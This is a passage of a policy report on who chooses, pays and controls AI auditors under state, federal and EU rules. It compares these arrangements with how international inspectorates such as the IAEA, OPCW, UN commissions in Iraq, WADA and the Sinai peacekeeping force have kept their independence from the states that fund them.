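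SB 813 creates a higher status, the "independent verification organization" (IVO) (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for auditors that want this designation. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is independent of the company in its operations and management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of the company's control.

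IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on changes in their funding that bear on conflicts of interest. But no company has to hire an IVO, and the law gives nobody the power to act on what an IVO finds.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 "is going to be the year of the AI audit". She expects other states, and possibly Congress, to follow. California could then require audits with a simple bill, because it would already have a list of qualified auditors. That bill would also keep the rule that lets a company pay for its own audit.

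### Should the state recognise private verifiers?

Under SB 813, the government would recognise private verifiers and developers would choose among them. Supporters say verifiers can bring expertise the state lacks and adapt faster than a statute. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements written into law could become obsolete before they took effect. The investment group Omidyar Network praised a "market-based" approach, in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and independent experts check whether AI systems achieve them.

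Critics of SB 813 fear that developers will choose whichever recognised verifier is easiest to satisfy, much as banks shopped around for credit ratings before 2008. Supporters' best answer is that the state can withdraw recognition from a lenient verifier. But the state would first have to learn that the verifier was lenient, and the bill doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a verifier's tests.

The original 2025 version of the bill would have given developers a much stronger incentive to shop around for a lenient verifier, because certification by any verifier would have provided the same legal protection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a certified developer would have had an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the other side proves its case.

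That version did have a stricter rule about money. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* says the certifying bodies had to be financially independent, but still urges lawmakers to be careful about who would certify that a company was making a good-faith effort.

#### How SB 813 changed

By July 2026, the bill no longer included the defence. An Assembly committee then added a weaker rule in response to feedback. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is relevant but doesn't decide the case. The same amendments added conflicts of interest and technical expertise to the criteria for choosing IVOs. The ban on payment tied to results is in the signed law but wasn't in the July text.

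These changes partly address the concern about leniency. A lenient certificate now gives less protection in court, and a developer can't offer a bonus for a good result. But the developer can still choose the verifier and decide whether to hire it again.

The July bill would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. On 24 August, lawmakers removed both the commission and its standards, which may have made the problem worse. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to cover every use of AI, while the Alliance for Secure AI had singled out the commission for praise.

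Under the signed law, applicants tell the state which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The day after the August amendments, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill had no real criteria for judging whether those methods were sound. It also wanted applicants to show experience, a track record or recognised accreditation. The association isn't a neutral critic, because it opposed the whole bill and would prefer companies to assess their own risks. But it's right that a state label could make a weak auditor look credible. The agency can fix much of this when it writes the detailed criteria.

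OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the compulsory audits in Illinois. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has also proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California adopted that idea.

### Washington: an accord and a draft

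The White House accord of September 2026 lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't settle how audits are funded. The accord is voluntary, so a company can break its promise by ignoring its auditor without breaking the law. OpenAI is relying on its embedded assessments to meet its commitments.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a firmer proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and set their rules on conflicts of interest. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials, records and access to staff, which the Illinois act doesn't mention.

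The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it, so it would catch Larkfield's absurd threshold. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general or discipline a verifier that broke the rules. But developers would still pick their own verifier from the licensed ones, so they would keep much of their incentive to shop around.

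In July, Trahan introduced bipartisan legislation in the House, and in September Gluck was still discussing what might happen if Congress passed it. A federal law could replace the Illinois audits in practice, but only if it requires audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. In that case, Illinois will let developers comply through the federal law instead of its own.

### The European Union: experts whom the Commission appoints

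The EU AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts to do it. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

It can use this power when the documents it has requested don't show whether a company is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a serious, large-scale danger from the most capable models. If it finds a problem, it can ask the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply.

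The act doesn't charge developers for these evaluations, so public funds would normally cover the cost. A developer under investigation therefore can't pick the experts, cut their pay or limit their questions. But it may still know far more about its model than the experts do. The Commission also decides whether to open an investigation, so a developer could go for years without one.

For routine testing, the EU relies on a Code of Practice, published in 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent external evaluators test them, in addition to running their own tests. The companies appoint these evaluators themselves. They can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20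 business days. Because few evaluators are available, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

#### Audits and fees under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an audit at least once a year, at their own expense. They choose the auditor, but must give it access to data and premises and may not interfere with its work.

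The independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor can't sell the company other services related to the matters it is auditing. It also can't audit the same company under the act for more than ten years in a row. The rule on other services would restrict the kind of other work that makes Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture awkward, although a consulting firm could still sell unrelated work to a company it audits.

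The services also pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them. The Commission divides its costs largely by user numbers, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

If an AI law copied this cap, a developer with a $2 billion profit would pay at most $1 million, and one with a loss would pay nothing, however many users it had. Some AI developers spend far more than they earn, so the formula could exempt companies that need close supervision from paying.

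Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and the EU's General Court ruled for them in September 2025. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions that billed each company, but it should have adopted the method in a separate, more general legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to correct the procedure. It didn't reject the idea of making companies pay for their own supervision, but the case shows that every part of a levy's formula needs a proper legal basis, including how users are counted.

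### Who chooses, pays, controls and gives orders

| Text | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who controls the work | Who may order the developer to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The auditor, within a scope set by law; the developer redacts the report | Nobody can halt a release; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The developer, if it wants or needs an audit | The developer may | The auditor, under state independence rules | Nobody, under these two laws |
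| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Developers pay towards the scheme's running costs | No audit required | The attorney general enforces the law |
| White House accord | Each company | Unsettled | Depends on each company's contract | The company keeps this power |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer, presumably, since it retains the verifier | The verifier, under federal rules | The centre can refer cases to the attorney general |
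| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | The Commission | Public funds, in practice | The Commission and its experts | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The code creates no fund | The evaluator, on terms agreed with the developer | The Commission, through the AI Act |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The auditor | The Commission can fine the platform |

Only the Commission's evaluations under the EU AI Act fully separate the developer's money from control over the auditor. The supervisory fees in Illinois, New York and the EU separate the two for regulators, but not for the auditors that companies hire.

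Illinois, California and the Digital Services Act ban certain conflicts of interest and any payment tied to results. For other conflicts, Illinois only requires the auditor to list them in its report and describe its procedures for managing them. SB 813 similarly requires an IVO to report a change in its funding if the change affects its independence, but sets no limit on the share of income an IVO can earn from one developer.

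## How have international inspectorates stayed independent of the states that fund them?

International inspectorates check the same countries that fund them and vote on who runs them. On paper, that's a worse conflict of interest than the one between OpenAI and Transluce, which takes no fee. Yet some inspectorates have published findings that their biggest funders hated, and their rules on money and staff help explain how.

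### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that some 180 countries aren't turning nuclear material into weapons. Under its statute, the cost of inspections is part of the agency's ordinary budget. The Board of Governors, a group of member countries that oversees the agency, divides that budget among all the members on a scale modelled on the UN's. Each country's dues, known as assessed contributions, depend mainly on the size of its economy and don't change with what the inspectors find.

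The statute also bars the agency's Director General and staff from taking instructions "from any source external to the Agency". Each member state promises not to try to influence them. Inspectors have a right to see relevant places and data at all times, and to talk to anyone whose job involves the nuclear material. Apollo has no such right at OpenAI, where it may speak only with approved employees. But a right of access doesn't guarantee access, and the agency's inspectors had to leave Iran after the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025.

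The members keep some power as a group. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of a conference of all the members, and controls the Director General's work. An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who must pass it on to the Board. The Board, which is made up of member governments, then calls on the country to fix the problem and informs the UN Security Council.

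The US pays about a quarter of the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget, and it clashed with the agency over Iraq. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The US invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. In 2005, the US opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but too few other governments supported its position, and the agency's Board reappointed him.

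#### Voluntary money and the monitoring of Iran

Members can also give the agency extra money. The statute puts voluntary contributions into a general fund, which the Board spends with the conference's approval. In practice, governments often give money for work they have chosen.

Some of the monitoring of Iran depended on these gifts. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The extra monitoring cost the agency about €9 million a year. At first the agency sought all of this money from donors. It later moved part of the cost into its regular budget, but still needed donors for nearly half.

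Donors to the International Atomic Energy Agency don't seem to have controlled its findings on Iran. The US left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, but the agency kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits. In July 2019, it reported that Iran had exceeded one of them.

Voluntary money can still influence what the agency works on. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a Korea Times opinion piece by two nuclear policy experts, describes how a group of large Western funders has pushed since the 1980s for budgets that don't grow, although the agency's workload keeps growing. Some governments then pay extra for the programmes they consider vital.

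Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of the agency's work rises from €100 million to €120 million. If the states that pay the most block an increase in the regular budget and offer the missing €20 million for projects they like, they control a sixth of the agency's spending without having to instruct any inspector.

#### Paying late

The US and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, and both have increasingly missed the payment deadline. Cash was already short in November 2025, when the EU (2025) urged every member to pay in full and on time. In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency couldn't meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* statement responds to a warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the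 members still hadn't paid.

The penalty for not paying is mild. A member loses its vote when its arrears reach the total it owed for the previous two years. A country that always pays a year late keeps its vote, and the US and China could together owe almost 90% of an annual budget before either lost its vote. The Korea Times piece says the rule has so far deterred long defaults, but also calls the current delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities.

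Grossi has been gentler with the states that pay. Asked in August about the US withholding money from the UN as a whole, he said he didn't find it "illogical" for a country to hold money back from an institution whose direction it disliked, though he added that the dues were an obligation, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General at the time, and the US can veto candidates.

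### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Most of its budget comes from assessed contributions, according to C&EN's *Effort to eliminate chemical weapons gets budget amid difficult talks* (2018). The treaty also requires countries that own chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, normally, for the inspectors who verify the destruction.

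For years, the US and Russia paid the OPCW to watch them destroy their chemical weapons. The OPCW's own staff ran the inspections, and the treaty bars those staff from taking instructions from any government. A country could reject individual inspectors in advance, much as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but it couldn't choose the replacements.

The payments caused trouble because they came late. The OPCW counted them as income for the year, but it could bill the countries only after an inspection, and they often took months to pay. In 2001, the OPCW ran short of cash and cut back its inspections, including those of ordinary chemical plants. Countries that pay late can weaken an inspectorate without meaning to. If the US and Russia had paid a deposit at the start of each year, the OPCW wouldn't have had to wait for the money.

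#### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002, the US forced out the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil. Less than two years earlier, the members had voted by acclamation to give him a second term. The US accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the US was preparing for war.

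The US first tried to remove Bustani in March, when it asked the Executive Council, a smaller body of member countries, to call on him to resign. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The US then called for a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him on 22 April with the votes of slightly fewer than half of the countries present (48 in favor, 7 against and 43 abstentions).

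Bustani challenged his dismissal from the OPCW at the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. He argued, among other things, that the US had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. In *Judgment No. 2232*, from 2003, the tribunal set aside the dismissal without ruling on that claim, but it wrote that the members had "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the US.

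The tribunal found that the members had convened the special session correctly, but it called their reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head. If members could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had a chance to present a defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani was not given.

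He had not asked for his job back. The tribunal awarded him the pay he would have earned until his term ended in May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving, and €50,000 of the €1 million he had sought in moral damages. Because the OPCW had to pay, all its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had demanded.

*The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* presents the ruling as important for the autonomy of international organisations. That seems legally right, since any later head of an agency can cite it. But the ruling came 15 months after the vote, and by then the US had long had the new Director-General it wanted. The prospect of a similar ruling might therefore do little to reassure an official who is deciding whether to defy a large funder.

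#### Syria and the shortfall of 2026

Voluntary contributions fund some of the OPCW's most disputed work. A joint UN-OPCW team determined who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria until Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate. The OPCW then set up its own team, and C&EN reported that voluntary contributions would fund it.

A team that relies on money from the governments most eager for an answer will be accused of letting them buy that answer. Russia has rejected the team's findings. It probably would have rejected them under assessed funding too, but it would at least have been one of the states paying for the work.

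The OPCW also depends on donations to clean up the remains of the former Syrian government's chemical weapons programme. Britain had committed £2.8 million to a trust fund for this work by late 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025).

Such gifts can't easily replace missing dues. In November 2026, the OPCW was still owed about €20 million of that year's dues, a quarter of its budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) quotes Sabrina Dallafior, the Director-General, calling the situation "precarious".

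The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) quotes a weapons expert as saying the US had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. If it has paid nothing since, it still owes €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW has used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared weapons.

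Germany and Spain gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons a total of €1.75 million in November. But they earmarked it for particular trust funds, so it can't cover the shortfall in the general budget, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026).

The US doesn't seem to have tied its payment to any finding by the inspectors. The State Department said it supports the OPCW's mission but keeps assessing whether the organisation spends American taxpayers' money responsibly, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The US may be cutting costs without meaning to influence anyone, but underpayment keeps inspectors from travelling whatever the motive.

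### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq complied. UNSCOM had to start work within weeks, and few people outside governments knew how to find a hidden missile. So it borrowed experts from governments, which usually kept paying their salaries. This got inspectors into Iraq quickly, and they oversaw the destruction of large stocks of weapons.

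But an inspector on loan from a government took orders from UNSCOM while depending on a ministry or an intelligence service at home for his salary and next promotion. From late 1996, Iraqi oil sales helped cover UNSCOM's running costs, but governments still supplied and paid many of the inspectors.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. UNSCOM had begun intercepting Iraqi communications to find hidden weapons, and the US had then taken over much of the operation. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned the previous August, made similar accusations. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for any country.

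Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, partly to excuse its obstruction, and the reports made that charge much easier to believe. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

#### What changed under UNMOVIC

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a commission headed by Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA before ElBaradei.

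| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | What the change fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Governments lent many of the inspectors | The UN employed them, and the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from governments | Inspectors no longer had a second boss at home |
| Salaries | Mostly the lending governments | Iraqi oil revenue, through the UN | No government could withdraw inspectors by ceasing to pay them |
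| Intelligence | Information passed in both directions | Blix accepted tips but refused to trade findings for them | Governments had less to gain from placing agents on the teams |

Iraq paid the whole bill for UN weapons inspections but had almost no control over the money. Under the sanctions of the time, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account, and 0.8% of the proceeds, or $80 million on $10 billion of oil, went to the inspections. Iraq could have cut off this money only by halting its oil exports, which would also have cut off the money for its food and medicine.

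It's hard to think of a cleaner separation of payment from control, but the arrangement is difficult to copy because it took a lost war and a trade embargo to set up. The steady income also allowed Blix to recruit and train people for more than two years before Iraq let them in in November 2002.

Blix's reports didn't consistently suit either side. In January 2003, he told the Security Council that Iraq didn't appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament, which helped the American case for war. By March he was reporting better cooperation, had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and wanted several more months for inspections. The US and its allies invaded that month. American teams later searched the country and didn't find any stockpiles either.

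The new rules couldn't give UNMOVIC the time it wanted. They also left it dependent on foreign intelligence services for tips about where to look, and Blix found many of the tips disappointing.

### The World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation that oversees the rules on banned drugs in sport and monitors whether countries' anti-doping bodies follow them. Governments pay agreed dues, and the Olympic movement matches what they pay. A government that doesn't pay can't sit on WADA's top decision-making panels.

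The US has withheld its dues to WADA since 2024. That year, the public learned that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned drug before the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, and that WADA had accepted China's explanation that they had unknowingly eaten contaminated food. An investigation cleared WADA's conduct, as Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* notes, but WADA had commissioned it.

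In February 2026, a new US law made the country's payment to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) depend on an audit by outside experts, which WADA refused. *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (AP, 2026) quotes WADA's president, Witold Bańka, who listed the audits the agency already undergoes and said that "the contribution is not conditional".

The American demand is reasonable, because someone should check WADA's work and a government that suspects a cover-up has few other ways to force a review. But WADA has a good reason to refuse. If the US can attach conditions to its dues, so can China and Russia, which in WADA's view, quoted in Hindustan Times, would "lead to chaos". Audits on a fixed schedule, agreed to by the members in advance, would address much of the American complaint without letting one payer decide when WADA is audited.

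So far, neither side has got what it wanted. WADA hasn't accepted the audit, and the US has lost its seat on the executive committee, where it could have pressed its complaints. By November 2026, the US owed WADA $11.4 million in contributions for three years, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Olympic movement could also withhold the money it pays to match those contributions, which would double WADA's loss to almost $23 million.

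In February, WADA said it was financially strong and that extra money from other governments had substantially reduced the damage. In November, however, its chief operating officer warned that the consequences could be severe. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA's risk committee now regards its finances as its biggest risk. WADA has cut research funding and left jobs vacant over the past two years, but it approved a 2027 budget 8.5% larger than this year's.

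### What protected the inspectors?

These cases suggest that inspectorates stayed most independent where countries owed money under a formula and inspectors answered to a single employer. The two Iraq commissions give the best evidence about employment, because both worked in Iraq for the Security Council and drew on Iraqi oil money. UNMOVIC's staff worked only for the UN, and it had no spying scandal comparable to UNSCOM's. But UNMOVIC inspected for less than four months and UNSCOM for more than seven years, so UNMOVIC had much less time for a scandal to arise.

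The monitoring of Iran is a partial exception to the claim about funding formulas. Much of the money came from voluntary contributions, yet the IAEA's findings didn't follow the wishes of its largest contributor. The inspectors were still IAEA staff under the same ban on outside instructions, which may have protected the findings. If so, what inspectors report depends more on their having one employer than on the funding formula, which has more influence over which questions get money.

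The OPCW had both protections in 2002 and still lost its Director-General, José Bustani. Three years later, the US failed to stop Mohamed ElBaradei's reappointment at the IAEA. The US was the largest contributor to both agencies, so its share of the budget can't explain the different outcomes. It needed other governments' votes, and it got enough of them only against Bustani. Spreading the power of appointment among many governments gives some protection, but not if most of them are willing to abstain.

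A formula for setting dues also doesn't ensure that states pay them. WADA was able to refuse the American demand partly because annual US dues are only about 7% of its 2027 budget. The US share of the OPCW's budget is about 20%, and OPCW inspectors may have to stop work.

A larger reserve would help. The OPCW's €8 million reserve covered less than half of what the US owed for the year. The hypothetical pooled fund for AI audits held a reserve as large as its biggest contributor's annual payment. A reserve on that scale would have given the OPCW €17 million, which could have covered most of this year's gap. An inspectorate could also cap any one member's payment, though the other members would then have to pay more.

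All of this evidence comes from disputes that became public. An inspectorate that quietly drops a question to keep a large funder happy may leave no vote, lawsuit or unpaid bill as evidence, so these cases probably make inspectorates look more independent than they are. The single-employer rule is also much harder to apply to UN peacekeepers, who remain members of their own countries' armies.

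## How have multinational field missions separated funding from command?

The commander of a multinational mission tells soldiers where to patrol, but they still belong to their own country's army, which can promote them, punish them or bring them home. Armies have therefore had to work out which powers a state keeps when it lends troops and which ones the mission gets, often with a third party paying for everything.

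### Full command and operational control

Full command covers everything an army can decide about its soldiers, including their orders, discipline, promotion and leave. It exists only inside a country's own armed forces, so a state that lends troops never gives it up. Operational control only lets a mission's commander direct the troops for agreed tasks, usually in a particular place or for a limited time, and the state can take it back.

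Fiji, for example, has sent soldiers since 1982 to the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), a peacekeeping organisation in Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. The two sides divide the decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which checkpoint the soldiers guard tonight | The mission |
| What they do if they see a forbidden tank | The mission |
| Whether to punish a soldier for sleeping on duty | The Fijian contingent's own commander |
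| Whether to put a soldier on trial for theft | Fiji |
| Whether the soldiers stay next year | Fiji |

A state can also limit the tasks its troops perform. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1982), reproduces a letter in which the MFO described the Dutch contribution as a signals unit that would run communications within and between the mission's camps. The mission's commander could decide which radio link the unit repaired first, but the Netherlands had not supplied it to serve as infantry.

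Power over an audit team can be split in the same way. If a consulting firm lends engineers to an AI audit, the head of the audit can decide which logs they read while the firm still controls their pay and careers.

### Sinai: the inspected governments help to pay

In the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, Israel agreed to leave Sinai, and both countries accepted limits on the forces they could keep near the border. They expected the UN to supervise these terms, but the Security Council couldn't agree to send a force. President Carter had promised both governments an alternative if that happened, as the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) recounts in *Origins March 26, 1979*. In August 1981, Egypt and Israel signed a Protocol that created the MFO outside the UN.

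The MFO staffs checkpoints, patrols the border area and watches over shipping through the Strait of Tiran. At least twice a month, it checks that both countries are keeping to the limits, and it carries out an extra check within 48 hours if either country asks for one.

#### The money

Under the MFO's Protocol, Egypt and Israel split equally whatever other sources don't cover. The US agreed in separate letters to share the cost. The US Code's *Multinational Force and Observers Participation* capped the American share at 60% until September 1982, while the force was setting up, and at one third of annual operating expenses after that. The MFO's *Independent auditor's report* gives the contributions for the year to September 2025:

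| Payer | Regular budget | Earmarked money |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | $24 million | None |
| Israel | $24 million | None |
| United States | $24 million | $10 million for protecting the force |
| Other governments | About $1.7 million | About $0.7 million |

The US and the two inspected governments therefore pay equal shares of the regular budget, but an extra $10 million from the US brought its share of all government contributions that year to about 40%.

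The three main funders review and approve the budget each year, according to the MFO's *Financial Information*. They commit their contributions on the first day of the financial year, and the MFO draws the money as needed. Neither Egypt nor Israel approves the cost of an individual inspection, so neither can refuse to pay for one it dislikes, as the American accounting firms did in 2000.

The MFO also has a reserve to cover budget deficits, which it built up from past surpluses. The reserve held $27.3 million in September 2025, more than any one funder's regular payment for the year.

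#### The command

Egypt and Israel jointly appoint a Director-General for a renewable four-year term. Under the Protocol, they can jointly replace the Director-General before the term ends. The Director-General hires staff, signs contracts, drafts the budget and determines whether someone has violated the treaty. He or she also appoints the Force Commander, who must have a different nationality and needs both governments' approval.

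Members of the force take instructions "only from the Director-General" and the chain of command below. In practice the Force Commander has operational control, the term the MFO itself uses, rather than full command, which states never lend. The Protocol's annex does grant the Force Commander "full command authority", but it also keeps the troops in their national service and leaves discipline to the commanders of the national contingents.

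The Force Commander must report findings to both governments at the same time, within 24 hours after a check or a confirmed violation. Egypt therefore can't read a finding about its tanks before Israel does and ask for softer wording. OpenAI, by contrast, will see Transluce's report before the public and can request redactions. The MFO's rules protect the two governments from each other but don't help outsiders, since its members may not disclose unpublished information without permission.

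#### Why the inspected governments don't buy leniency

According to the MFO's own history, having Egypt and Israel pay would give them a healthy sense of identification with the organisation, but it also forced the negotiators to find ways to ensure objectivity. The joint appointment and the simultaneous reports probably helped with this, but the payers' opposed interests probably helped more, because if Egypt pushed for a lenient Director-General, it would get lenient inspections of Israel as well.

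Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, could make a similar arrangement with its rival Ashdown. Each would promise not to train a model above a certain size unless it has passed a safety test. They would jointly hire one auditor to check both companies, split the bill, and agree that neither can dismiss the auditor alone. Each company would pay for an audit of itself but also get a reliable check on its rival.

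This works only while Larkfield and Ashdown want to hold each other to the promise. Egypt and Israel have sometimes agreed to let Egypt bring more troops into Sinai than the treaty allowed, so it could fight militants there. That's reasonable, because the limits exist mainly for the two countries' own security. But if Larkfield and Ashdown agreed to drop the safety test, they could both save money while everyone else bore the risk, so someone outside the industry would need a say in any change to the auditor's mandate.

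The treaty has held for more than four decades, which is encouraging but doesn't prove much about the MFO. Both governments had other strong reasons to keep the peace, including large amounts of American aid.

#### American influence

The Protocol gives the US no vote on the Director-General, but in the accompanying letters the three governments agreed that the post would go to an American whom the US suggested. The first Director-General, Leamon Hunt, was a retired American diplomat. Elizabeth Dibble, whom the MFO's *Supporting States Visits* (2025) names as Director-General, is also a former American diplomat. Egypt and Israel can turn down a candidate, but the US decides whom they consider.

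The US also lends troops and civilian observers, and the observers do much of the checking. US law allows up to 1,200 American troops in the force, on terms that the President sets. It limits them to the functions in the treaty and the Protocol, which should stop a President from giving them other work in Sinai. Congress approves the American share of the budget each year, so it could cut the money.

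Both governments would take a threat to withdraw seriously. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, tried to pull American troops out in the early 2000s, and Mark Esper considered it in 2020. The troops stayed both times, though in smaller numbers after Rumsfeld's attempt. Both men wanted to free up soldiers, and there's no public sign that either was trying to change what the observers reported.

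The US can therefore shape the mission a great deal without giving it orders. It has less reason to distort a report than an AI developer would, because the mission does not inspect American forces. But the US has its own interests in the region, and any payer who wanted to influence an inspectorate's findings would value the right to suggest its head.

### Somalia: Europe paid and the African Union commanded

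The African Union (AU) has had troops in Somalia since 2007, fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The case shows what payers can do to a mission they don't command, but because this is a combat mission, we can't use it to learn whether payment biases an inspector's findings.

For years, the EU paid the soldiers' monthly stipends while the AU appointed the mission's leaders. The UN supplied fuel, food and medical care through what is now the UN Support Office in Somalia (UNSOS). Uganda, Burundi, Kenya, Ethiopia and Djibouti provided most of the troops.

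The AU's force commander formally had operational control, but the governments that had lent the troops often gave them orders directly, especially where a neighbour such as Kenya or Ethiopia had its own security interests. The EU could not order troop movements.

#### The 2016 cut

In January 2016, the EU cut its payments for the stipends by 20%, from $1,028 a month for each soldier to about $822. With roughly 22,000 troops, the cut came to about $4.5 million a month. The EU wanted other donors, including African states, to pay more.

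The AU couldn't find anyone to fill the gap, so the governments and their soldiers had to absorb it. Governments had typically been keeping about $200 of each stipend, and they could now either give up that money or pass the cut on to soldiers in a dangerous war. Kenya's president complained publicly. Uganda, which also had other grievances, said it would withdraw by the end of 2017 but eventually stayed.

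The EU also had a dispute with Burundi that year. It had suspended direct aid to Burundi's government over human rights abuses and didn't want to keep sending the soldiers' stipends through that government. Burundian troops went unpaid for months. In early 2017, after threatening to bring them home, Burundi agreed with the AU to pay them through a commercial bank.

The EU had good reasons for both decisions. It had no duty to pay forever, and financing a government it accused of serious abuses would have been hard to defend. Neither decision was an order to the AU's troops, but each put the AU's operation at risk.

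allAfrica's *Rethinking the AU's Somalia Peace Mission After US Funding Cuts* describes a more direct effect. In 2018, the EU threatened to withdraw its funding altogether. The mission had lacked an exit strategy until then, and the threat helped to prompt the AU's decision to leave by December 2021. The Somali authorities weren't ready to take over by that date, so in 2022 the AU replaced the mission with another that had an almost identical mandate.

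#### The American reversal of 2026

The current AU mission, AUSSOM, began in January 2025. It relies on UNSOS for supplies, and the US is a key contributor to UNSOS's budget.

On 1 July 2026, the US told the AU that it wouldn't fund the mission beyond the end of the year. It was unhappy that Somalia's government hadn't taken full charge of the country's security. The US said it would not veto a renewal of the mission's mandate in the Security Council but would block any UN logistical or operational support. The AU would have kept its mandate and its command of the troops but lost the UN's fuel, food and medical care.

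The mission's supplies were already under strain. UNSOS had spent 25% less than its approved 2025/26 budget of $520.6 million, according to allAfrica's *Private Meeting On the African Union Support and Stabilization Mission in Somalia*. The separate trust fund that pays for supplies to Somali soldiers fighting alongside the AU ran so short that fuel and ration deliveries stopped between May and July. They resumed only after Britain gave £1 million in August.

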